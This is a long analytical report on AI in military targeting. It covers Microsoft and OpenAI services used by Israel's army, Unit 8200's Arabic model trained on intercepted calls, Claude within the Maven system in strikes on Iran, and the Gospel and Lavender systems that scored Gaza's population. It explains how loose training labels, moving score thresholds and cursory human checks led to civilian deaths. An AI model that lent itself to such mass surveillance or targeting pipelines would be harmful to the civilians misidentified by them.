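Much of this work ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the army used it to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. He could search a 50-page document for conversations between two particular people, or find passages where people gave each other directions. The army could then compare the results with its own targeting systems to work out a location.

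In March 2024 the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI models nearly 200 times as much as it had just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024 it had doubled the data it stored on Microsoft's servers, to more than 13.6 petabytes. The increase in model use may partly reflect a low starting point, and the records do not show which OpenAI models the army used. Heavy use of translation tools also reveals little about the number of targets, since an army may translate many calls without any of them leading to a strike.

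The Israeli military told reporters that AI tools produce more targets faster without loss of accuracy, and that they had often helped reduce civilian casualties. It declined to answer detailed questions about the commercial models. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Commercial language models could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers and official documents but not the spoken dialects, according to Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an Israeli intelligence officer who described himself as the leader of a project to fix the problem. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, found the lecture in which he said this and confirmed the project with three security sources.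 Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, was training its own large language model on intercepted conversations. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic.

The unit had first asked OpenAI for direct access to its model, to run on an internal system with no outside connection, but OpenAI refused. After October 2023, reservists who worked on language models at technology companies joined the effort. Even calls with no intelligence value were useful for training the model on everyday speech. A security source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say he was waiting outside the school.

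Training on dialect should reduce errors from unfamiliar speech, but the sources expected the army to ask the model about specific people, and its answers could be wrong. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees on the project as reservists, said such a tool could tell an officer whether two people had ever met. He also warned that models often give answers that make no sense. An analyst can check a "yes" by asking for the call that proves it, but a wrong "no" is harder to catch because there is no single recording to check it against.

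The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it. Smaller models were already in use, mostly for arrests in the occupied West Bank. They transcribed and translated calls, picked out people who expressed anger at the occupation, and, according to one source, predicted who might throw stones at soldiers. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read intercepts in Hebrew and choose suspects themselves. One source said a division commander simply wanted 100 arrests a month.

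This arrangement bypasses the unit's language experts, who are the people most likely to recognise a bad translation. The rule about Arabic-speaking reviewers covers identifying targets, and it is unclear whether it applies to arrests. The army replied only that its professionals follow a rigorous process to ensure the intelligence is as accurate as possible.

### Microsoft cuts off some services

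In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it supplied Israel's Ministry of Defence with cloud and AI services, including translation, under terms that required human oversight. That August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was storing recordings from the mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians on Azure. Microsoft opened a review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI services for one unit.

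Microsoft acted because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It did not investigate whether the recordings had led to air strikes, and would have had little means of doing so, because it reviewed only its own business records, not the customer's files. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, did not change the findings. The company still provides the ministry with Azure AI services, including translation.

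The restriction also showed how an army can lose the ability to check its transcripts. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on an American prosecution of a Gazan accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. Israel's security service told the FBI that it had been unable to open the original recordings since the cut-off, though it had already given the FBI six copies. The defendant asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies, and the court had not yet ruled at the time of the report. Unit 8200 had reportedly made extra backups before the cut-off, but these recordings were apparently not among them. If a court needs the original audio to trust a recording, an officer approving a strike based on a translated summary has at least as much reason to want it.

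### Claude in the Maven Smart System

In the United States, Anthropic's Claude is the best-known language model in targeting. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). By February 2026, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) described Claude as deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System.

Reporters agree that the US military used Claude in the war on Iran, but they describe its role differently. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* summarises an early report in The Washington Post, which published a longer account on 11 March. A week later, Semafor's technology editor described a smaller role for Claude in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*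 (Albergotti, 2026).

| Account | Reported role |
|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, quoted by Olson | Claude helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles |
| The Washington Post's early report, summarised by Oninvest | A "Claude-based" Maven suggested hundreds of targets, located them and ranked them |
| The Washington Post, 11 March | Maven suggested, located and ranked targets; pairing it with Claude sped up the campaign |
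| Albergotti | Claude scanned and summarised documents; Maven can suggest targets |

The Post's March account and Albergotti's both describe Maven as the system that suggests targets. The Post's sources credited the combination of Maven and Claude with turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations, while Albergotti's described Claude's contribution. The claim that Claude itself chose hundreds of targets comes from reading "Claude-based Maven" as a single program.

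Still, a summary can affect which targets people choose. In the warehouse example, suppose the file is 40 pages long and one line on page 31 mentions that a charity has rented the north end. If the model leaves out that line, every sentence in its summary may still be accurate, but the officer who reads it will see a missile store and will not learn about the charity. It is unclear from these accounts whether Maven's ranking software also uses Claude's summaries.

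A language model could also find missing information. Albergotti argues that a simple internet search might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because public sources showed a school there. Software can read far more of those sources than a targeteer can, but someone has to ask for the search and act on what it finds.

Albergotti also reported in March that language models were a long way from being able to make targeting decisions, although Palantir expected them to do more of the planning and perhaps eventually make such decisions. Models have improved quickly since then, so the first claim is better evidence of how the military used Claude at the time than of what newer models can do.

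### Anthropic's limits on use

Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its dispute with the Pentagon grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, later said he had feared that Claude might refuse a request during the next operation and put troops at risk.

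In late February the administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, the military was using Claude in the attack on Iran, according to Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026). Anthropic sued in March.

In its complaint, the company cited press reports that the military had used Claude in Iran after the ban. The Washington Post reported that the administration was meanwhile replacing Claude with rival AI tools in its networks.

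Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have kept Claude out of Maven, where a person approves each strike. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the use of Claude in Iran had not violated the company's policies because a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike, so he was relying on the military's general practice without knowing what the model had produced or how closely anyone had checked it. Microsoft was in a similar position with its Israeli customer.

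### Tracing a strike back to a model

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), relaying The Washington Post, is one of many reports that include this number in their coverage of Claude, but nobody has published how many of those targets Claude's output affected. Some had probably been on American lists for years, and many came from Israeli intelligence. If a target was old, Claude may only have shortened a document that the analyst already knew, but if it was added the week before, Claude's summary could have been most of what the approving officer read. To tell these cases apart, the military would need to compare the model's answers with the analysts' edits and the final target files.

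Even an investigation of a single strike may not establish what role AI played. In November 2023 an Israeli air strike in southern Lebanon hit a car and killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped to pinpoint every target in the previous three years. He thought that in this case AI had probably identified a house, other intelligence had placed someone there, and people in the target room had then decided to strike a car that left it. The error could have occurred at any of those steps. The military denied that AI systems were in use during the strike itself, but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target.

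## Insider testimony: the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Much of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes from intelligence officers who used it and spoke to journalists. Two investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call contain the most detail. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, some of whom were describing earlier wars. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published the following April, draws on interviews with six officers who had served in the current war and worked directly with AI targeting. All of these sources were anonymous, and Abraham refers to several of them by a letter.

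They described three main systems:

| System | What it produces | Who has described it |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) | Buildings and other sites to strike | The army, a former chief of staff, a former government adviser, intelligence officers |
| Lavender | A score for each person, showing how likely he is to be a militant | Six intelligence officers; the army calls it a database |
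| Where's Daddy? | An alert that a tracked person has entered his home | Intelligence officers |

### The Gospel

Officers told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value, after three weeks of strikes in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2019 the army set up a targeting directorate with hundreds of staff to build a "bank" of targets before the next war.

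According to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the directorate combines drone footage, intercepted communications, other surveillance data, public sources and records of how individuals and crowds move. The Gospel processes this material and suggests locations for brigades and divisions to strike. Nobody has published how it weighs the different kinds of data. In principle, if an intercepted call links a suspected militant to a house and a drone has filmed him entering it, software that stores both records under one address can propose the house without anyone searching for the connection.

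In the NPR report *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (OPB, 2023), Tal Mimran, a former targeting adviser to the Israeli government, said that the suggestion then goes to a human analyst. An officer who had worked in the directorate told +972 Magazine that staff followed a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer told the magazine that a person looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. The army said in a statement on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel produces targets quickly by improving accurate, high-quality intelligence.

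The same officers sorted the targets of Israeli air strikes into four classes:

- **Tactical targets** are ordinary military ones, such as rocket launchers, weapons stores and armed squads.
- **Underground targets** are mainly tunnels, many of which run beneath houses.
- **Power targets** are high-rises and public buildings, including universities, banks and government offices. Three officers who had worked on such strikes said that the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.
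- **Operatives' homes** are private houses that the army destroys to kill one resident.

The officers connected the Gospel specifically with the last class, saying it recommended the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Senior commanders go into the tunnels when a war starts, so the homes it found tended to belong to junior members.

It is less clear how much the Gospel contributed to the power targets, which made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets the army said it bombed in the first five days. One officer said that in earlier wars his superiors had asked him to look for high-rises with "half a floor" they could attribute to Hamas. Another said every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it. Hamas governed the territory, so an office or a tenant with some link to it was easy to find. Software that connects addresses to Hamas could therefore propose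 a great many buildings whose links to the group were all real, even if most had little military importance. The air force's chief of staff said all of these attacks had a legitimate military target.

### Fifty targets a year and a hundred a day

Aviv Kochavi, the army's chief of staff until January 2023, gave the best-known figures for the directorate's output in Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the war of May 2021 the directorate's AI "machine" produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them.

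Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase. Kochavi had claimed a much smaller increase seven months earlier. JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* quotes him as saying that the army now needed a month or two, depending on the front, to find as many targets as it used to find in a year, which would be a six- to twelvefold increase.

Both statements could be accurate. The smaller one compares similar periods on several fronts, while the larger one compares a whole year in Gaza with single days of war, when new intelligence arrives constantly and everyone is working on the same problem. The yearly figure of 50 also cannot include wartime, because the army struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza during the 51 days of fighting in 2014, or about 100 a day. Analysts may have identified many of those targets before the war, but the total still shows how much the comparison depends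 on the year chosen.

Mimran told NPR that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, which fits Kochavi's figure of 50 for a quiet year. The directorate had hundreds of people, so some of the increase probably came from extra staff. But at Mimran's rate, even 400 officers would produce only about three to seven targets a day, so software, looser standards or both must account for much of the rest.

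Kochavi did not explain what he counted as a target. The army attacked only half of the 100, so at least some were probably nominations. The other half may have failed a check or stayed in the target bank for later.

Early in 2023 the officer in charge of the target bank told The Jerusalem Post that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. That lead did not last. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, also carried by the NZ Herald, cited two people familiar with the operation who said the army used the Gospel to refill the bank so that bombing could continue without a break. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, senior officers argued over whether AI-generated intelligence was good enough, whether staff scrutinised it enough, and whether the emphasis on AI had weakened the army's other intelligence skills.

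### How Lavender scores people

Before October 2023, the army reserved the term "human target" for senior militants whom its lawyers allowed it to kill at home with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior militant, find his address and phone number, and establish when he was at home, which was manageable for a few dozen names.

The officers who spoke to Abraham said that after the Hamas attack, the army made every member of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad a human target, regardless of rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, and the army did not know who most of them were. B., a senior officer, said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war.

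Lavender, a system that scores people, was supposed to identify militants. Developers gave it data on known militants, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for those characteristics and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.

A 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, gives some idea of what the characteristics might be. Its author used the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", and five sources in Unit 8200 told Abraham that he was the unit's commander. He wanted to remove what he called a human bottleneck in finding and approving targets. The book describes how to build a "target machine" with hundreds or thousands of features, such as:

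- belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant
- changing phones every few months
- changing address often

People choose the first features, and the machine later finds others on its own. The author expected people to keep making the decision to attack.

Abraham also obtained a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", who ran Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants and had found commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. He said that his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that "people of flesh and blood" made the final decisions.

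Neither the book nor the lecture mentions Lavender by name. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), based on the same six officers' accounts, points out that they do not reveal exactly which data were used to train Lavender or how it reached its conclusions. The WhatsApp example, which commentators often repeat as fact, is therefore a well-informed guess about Lavender.

If Lavender used features like these, the war would have made them less reliable. By late November 2023, 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes. A man who had moved twice, borrowed a phone and joined a large WhatsApp group about where to find water might show all three of the book's warning signs. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 adjusted the algorithm during the first weeks of the war, so the unit may have corrected for some of this.

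### Rescue workers in the training data

A source who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. It had trained Lavender partly on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and on civil defence workers, who do rescue work.

A mistake in the training data affects more people than a mistake about one person. If some people labeled "operative" are rescue workers, the model learns that a rescue worker's pattern of calls is suspicious and gives high scores to other people with similar patterns. The source also said that the choice made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians when the army applied it to the whole population.

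Other officers reported errors that fit this explanation. They said Lavender flagged police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because these people communicated much as militants did.

### The moving threshold

The officers said Lavender's score threshold kept changing. B. told Abraham that commanders constantly shouted at his team for more targets. On days when too few people scored high enough, he said, the army attacked people with lower scores.

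B. said that Lavender produced 37,000 potential human targets at its peak, and four of the six officers gave roughly that number. He added that the number changed constantly because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Broader definitions brought in civil defence staff and police officers, and B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on them. The army denied that any such kill list existed, and told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives it could lawfully attack.

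Prewar American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. The list of 37,000 names also covered Islamic Jihad, so the names in excess of that range may not all be errors. The comparison also doesn't measure how many real members Lavender missed.

The figure of 37,000 is better evidence about the threshold, because it counts the people above a cutoff that the army chose at a time when commanders wanted more names.

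### A check of several hundred names

Officers used Lavender only as an aid until about two weeks into the war, when the army approved it for general use. Intelligence staff had checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had flagged and found that it was right 90 percent of the time. From then on, the officers told Abraham, their superiors expected them to treat its output almost as an order. They did not have to find out why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

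Taking a random sample was sensible, and the sample was large enough. With 300 names, chance would usually move a result of 90 percent by only three or four percentage points either way.

The more serious problem is that it is unclear what counted as a correct identification. Abraham first describes the 90 percent as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later writes that the other 10 percent were not members of its military wing at all. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry would meet the first standard but not the second. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who had labelled the training data, they would have marked a rescue worker as a correct identification.

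If the checkers looked at the same phone records as Lavender, they could easily have missed a phone that had changed hands, since the records would still contain its previous owner's calls. None of the officers explained how the checkers decided.

The sample also tested Lavender only at the threshold in use at the time, so the army would have needed to repeat the check each time it lowered it. The officers do not mention any repeat. Finally, the sample measured whether Lavender had picked the right sort of person, so it did not cover errors in locating him afterwards.

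### One name through the system

Suppose a junior Hamas fighter gives his phone to his older brother, a baker. The phone's owner has a high score because of the fighter's old calls, but the baker now answers the phone.

An officer would listen to the person's voice to check that it was a man's. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. He told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

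The baker would pass this check, which could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to another man. According to B., that was the most common error. A target would give his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army would bomb that person at home with his family. The check also could not catch a man who had been mistaken for a militant with the same name and nickname.

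The army said in its statement that its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful to attack. The officers said that for junior suspects early in the war, the only identity check was of the person's sex. B. said they had done further checks at first but stopped once the system seemed to be right most of the time.

The officer next copied the name into tracking software. Several such programs, including Where's Daddy?, together followed thousands of people at once. The army's surveillance systems had already linked people to family houses. One officer called the method "broad hunting": staff put in hundreds of names and waited to see whom they could kill.

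Fairly junior officers could decide whom to add. One said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. It made sense to him at the time, but he later saw it as a serious decision that someone more senior should have made. Another officer said that some of the people Lavender marked were minors, and that operatives were normally over 17 but this was not a condition.

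When the software registered that the baker had come home, it alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. The officers told Abraham that attacking people at home was a first choice, because a house was much easier to find than a man on the move. They agreed with the army that Hamas often operated from civilian buildings, but said there was no military activity in most of these homes.

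The officers did not explain in detail how the software detected that someone was home. Human Rights Watch (2024) has questioned whether mobile phone location alone is accurate enough for a strike. If the software relied on the phone, it would have tracked the baker instead of the fighter, the same kind of error as in the Takhar strike.

If the expected number of civilian deaths was within the current limit, the army chose a weapon. Three officers said the army killed junior suspects only with unguided bombs, which are cheaper and tend to bring down the whole house. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people", one of them said. The army left junior suspects in high-rises alone because it would not use an expensive precision bomb to hit a single floor.

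CNN reported in December 2023 that American intelligence estimated about 45 percent of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. The estimate fits the officers' account but does not show whom those bombs were meant for. The army told The Guardian that such bombs are standard weapons and that its pilots use them with high precision.

Hours could pass between the alert and the strike. One officer recalled a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Three officers said they had seen a strike on a family home whose target turned out not to be there. Staff sometimes checked a target's location again, but at other times they accepted his having been there in the last few hours as sufficient.

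In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target was dead and who had died with him. The officers said that the army dropped this step for junior suspects to save time. The air force reported whether the building had collapsed, and the targeting team moved on, so it would not find out if the dead man was a civilian mistaken for a militant.

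Because the army did not follow up on strikes, it had only the original sample as a basis for the 90 percent figure. Follow-up would have provided an ongoing test of Lavender and its tracking software, with hundreds of new cases.

### Disagreements over dates

The officers disagree on how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One, E., told Abraham that it lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. But the army reportedly approved Lavender's automatic use about two weeks into the war. Another officer said that the tracking programs held several thousand names in the first two weeks, mostly of known fighters and people who had crossed into Israel on 7 October, and that tens of thousands more from Lavender's lists were added a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

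If E. is right, most of the bombing of junior suspects happened before the sample of several hundred names was checked, and Lavender's automatic use mattered less than the rest of the article suggests. If the other officer is right, the bombing went on well into November. They may have served in different units, or their memories of a chaotic month may be inexact. Settling this would require the dated target files. By April 2024, sources said, the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. By then most homes were damaged or destroyed and their residents had scattered, so the software could no longer match people to houses.

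### Reasons for trusting the system

Not all the officers regretted using Lavender. B. thought it had proved itself. He said everyone in the room had lost someone on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier."

This is a reasonable argument about scoring. A grieving officer who reads a file might see a militant in every young man, and software would at least treat two similar files alike. But grief could still affect how people defined an operative and where they set the threshold, and the same officers described the mood among those people as vengeful. When B.'s commanders shouted for more targets, the software was no restraint, because lowering the threshold produced more.

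Another officer defended the system because it saved time. He said it was worth having someone verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and that in a war the army had to accept a margin of error. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A more careful check may still have been feasible. At an hour per name, 200 officers working 12-hour days would have needed about 15 days. Those officers had other work, and in wartime an hour may not be enough to establish who someone is, but it would be enough to ask whether a phone had recently changed hands.

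A third officer called Lavender's junior suspects "garbage targets" and was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill a foot soldier. He still found targeting them more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises purely for deterrence.

### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

*Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a 2025 +972 Magazine investigation, draws on interviews with 15 officers from military intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. The officers said that when the army did not know exactly where a commander was hiding underground, it bombed whole residential blocks to crush the tunnels beneath. The software seems to have been much more useful for finding junior men with fixed addresses than for finding their leaders.

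In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered a documentary, *NAZA*, at the Venice Film Festival. The title is an Israeli military abbreviation for the civilians whom planners expect a strike to kill. Xu (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Global People*, reports that 24 people from the army and intelligence services appear in the film with altered faces and voices. They describe software that analysed the calling patterns of known Hamas members and searched tens of thousands of monitored phones for similar patterns. They say the army then attacked the owners of the selected numbers at night. The army denied the film's content.

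The film's account closely resembles the 2024 account of Lavender, except in scale. Abraham's earlier sources said that Lavender scored most of Gaza's population, far more than the tens of thousands of phones the film's interviewees described. The interviewees may have been describing a later stage or another program. Twenty-four interviewees are much stronger evidence than six sources, but the film is not fully independent confirmation because Abraham worked on both projects and some of the same officers may appear in each.

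According to Xu, interviewees also said that the AI targeting system had killed tens of thousands of civilians. They were in a weaker position to know this. The 2024 officers themselves said that the army often did not find out who had died in a strike. Counting deaths due to AI would also require separating them from deaths in strikes the army would have carried out anyway.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that software produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The officers' testimony supports much of this for the homes of junior militants. The army first widened its policy there, then turned to Lavender because its staff could not process so many people by hand. The argument is weaker for the high-rises, since officers had already justified such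 strikes in earlier wars by identifying half a floor as a military target. It is also weaker for the blocks above the tunnels, which the army bombed because it lacked a precise location for its targets.

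## How far the reporting on Gaza can be trusted

Most of what people repeat about Lavender comes from six anonymous officers and one journalist, Yuval Abraham. He shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian before publication, so its article and his +972 story are one piece of evidence, though some readers have counted them as two. A summary listed in the AI Incident Database, an online archive of harm linked to AI, describes The Guardian as confirming the +972 story. The Guardian also produced *NAZA*, Abraham's 2026 documentary, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), and the film draws partly on earlier reporting.

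### Reports with new sources

The New York Times did the most additional reporting. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on dozens of military records and a reporting team's interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. More than 25 of them had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Sixteen people told the team about databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that list suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. At least ten of those 16 were not among Abraham's six officers.

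Only three officers told the Times that some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. All three could be among Abraham's six sources, so the Times may not have found any new witnesses for this allegation.

The Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald draws on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people. Some of them gave details that Abraham's article lacks. Two said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. These details suggest the Post found at least some new witnesses.

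Mednick and colleagues also had new officers and internal company records, but their main findings concern translation and commercial AI services.

By December 2024, any witness could have read Abraham's article and picked up details from it. Three people told the Post that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's Lavender score. Their testimony is firmer evidence than the 2021 book, but the WhatsApp detail is also among the most repeated in the earlier coverage. The same people mentioned another factor, having one's name in Hamas files, which is not among the examples Abraham took from the book.

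### The army's account

The Israeli army (IDF, 2024) gives its fullest account on a web page that it last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says the Gospel suggests physical objects for an analyst to study because they may have a military link.

Under the army's procedures, an analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion, and nobody may identify a target from either tool's output alone. An authorised intelligence officer approves the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. The army says the tools make analysts more precise and less prone to error, but gives no figures to support this.

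The IDF's earlier reply to The Guardian, from April 2024, went further and denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The Guardian's copy, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), opens with a sentence that does not appear on the army's website. That sentence calls some of the claims baseless and others a misunderstanding of the army's rules and the law, but the army did not specify which claims were which. UPI (2024) reported that days later a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

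### Differences of wording

Some of the dispute is only about terms. Lavender can be both a database and a scoring system, since a database can store a score next to each name. The Times's sources also called it a database.

The word "target" also causes confusion. The army says its tools cannot generate targets on their own, yet its former chief of staff said the "machine" produced 100 a day, and in February 2025 the army told Mednick and colleagues that its AI tools "make more targets faster". These statements are compatible if the first refers to approved targets and the others to nominated ones.

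The army also calls it completely false that AI selects targets autonomously, but the officers Abraham interviewed made a weaker claim, that a person approved the machine's choice after about 20 seconds. Elliott notes in *Expedient or Reckless* that the army had not explicitly denied the 20 seconds, and the 2026 page gives no review times either.

The army also denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, but this denial does not address the officers' claim that the army preferred to attack junior suspects at home.

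The army and the officers could both be right about the bombs. The army says that a clear majority of its munitions were guided, and the officers say that it used unguided ones on junior suspects. The American estimate that 45 percent were unguided is consistent with both claims, though it implies that only a slim majority, 55 percent, were guided.

### Rules and practice

Two contradictions remain. The first is whether the army used software to estimate who was a militant. Abraham's officers and three of the Post's sources say it did, but the army replied in April 2024 that it does not. The reply is in the present tense, so it could be literally true if the army had stopped by then. The 2026 page has no equivalent denial.

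The second disagreement is over independent checking. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, proposes that the army is describing how its tools and procedures should work, while the officers are describing what happened under pressure. This explains a good deal of the disagreement, since a written rule can require a full examination even when a team with hundreds of names to get through listens to a voice for only a few seconds.

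It does not explain everything, however. Abraham's officers said that their superiors approved the shortcut, so they were describing orders as well as habits. The army told the Times that treating a Lavender listing as sufficient was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. The second claim is about practice, and it cannot be true of every unit if the three officers are right.

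Differences between units may explain some of the disagreement, since an officer from a careful unit could honestly find the practices in Abraham's article unfamiliar. At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of checking varied. Some would confirm a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The Post's sources said that vetting a suggestion from the Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours.

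The army's page describes the regulations now in force, and the army says it updates its standard procedure as needed. If the Post's two sources are right that the requirement fell from two pieces of intelligence to one, the current text does not show what analysts had to do in October 2023.

Elliott also argues from the pace of the bombing. The army announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that ten military lawyers were on duty at once. That would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. In a comment under the article, Cox, a former American military lawyer, objected that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that trained commanders can apply the law themselves. Many of those targets also came from a bank that staff had vetted before the war. The 100 hours ended more than a week before the army reportedly approved Lavender for general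 use, so the 17-minute figure is weak evidence of how people used it.

### Publicity, a lecture and a book

Some of the best corroboration comes from statements the army made before it had to respond to a scandal. After the 2021 war, officials said that Israel had fought its "first AI war" and compared their target platform to a factory, according to a Guardian passage that OODA Loop reproduces. In November 2023, the army issued a press release announcing that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, the Post reported.

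The army had reasons to exaggerate then, since a reputation for advanced technology can deter enemies and impress allies. It now has reasons to play the software down, because South Africa's genocide case against Israel raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions. The earlier publicity is good evidence that the tools existed and that commanders valued their speed, but it is no evidence that anyone skipped a check.

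In a 2023 lecture, "Col. Yoav" described ranking people by their similarity to known militants. The lecture predates the war and is independent of Abraham's sources, so the army's denial that it uses a system to predict who is a militant is the least convincing part of its account. The book by the unit's commander, whom the Post names as Yossi Sariel, shows that he wanted such a system, but it is weaker evidence because it proposes a system rather than describing one in use. Both men said that people would make the final decision, which supports the army's account of how the system was meant to work.

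Other sources support B.'s memory of commanders shouting for more targets. Eleven officers and officials told the Times that the air force used up much of its vetted target bank within days, and five officers said that many staff were encouraged to propose a set number of targets a day. Ben Daniel cites an account in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

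### Anonymity and motive

Cox objects more broadly that Elliott accuses an army of serious crimes on the word of people whose reliability outsiders cannot assess. Meyer (2024) similarly warned readers in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval, which gives the officers good reason to stay anonymous but also makes it dangerous for them to hand over the documents that could prove them right.

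The sources' motives were mixed. B. told Abraham that he gave the interview partly because he thought the killing would help Hamas recruit and leave Israelis less safe, but he also defended Lavender. The officer who admitted adding names to the tracking software on his own initiative made himself look bad, which people who invent stories to damage an institution seldom do.

Abraham chose the witnesses and arranged their testimony, and he has a definite opinion about the war. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) calls the killing of Palestinian civilians calculated and intentional. *The language of extermination* (Kampmark, 2026) reports that the army accuses the filmmakers of giving a distorted and misleading picture of its targeting. Neither position establishes whether an officer checked any particular name.

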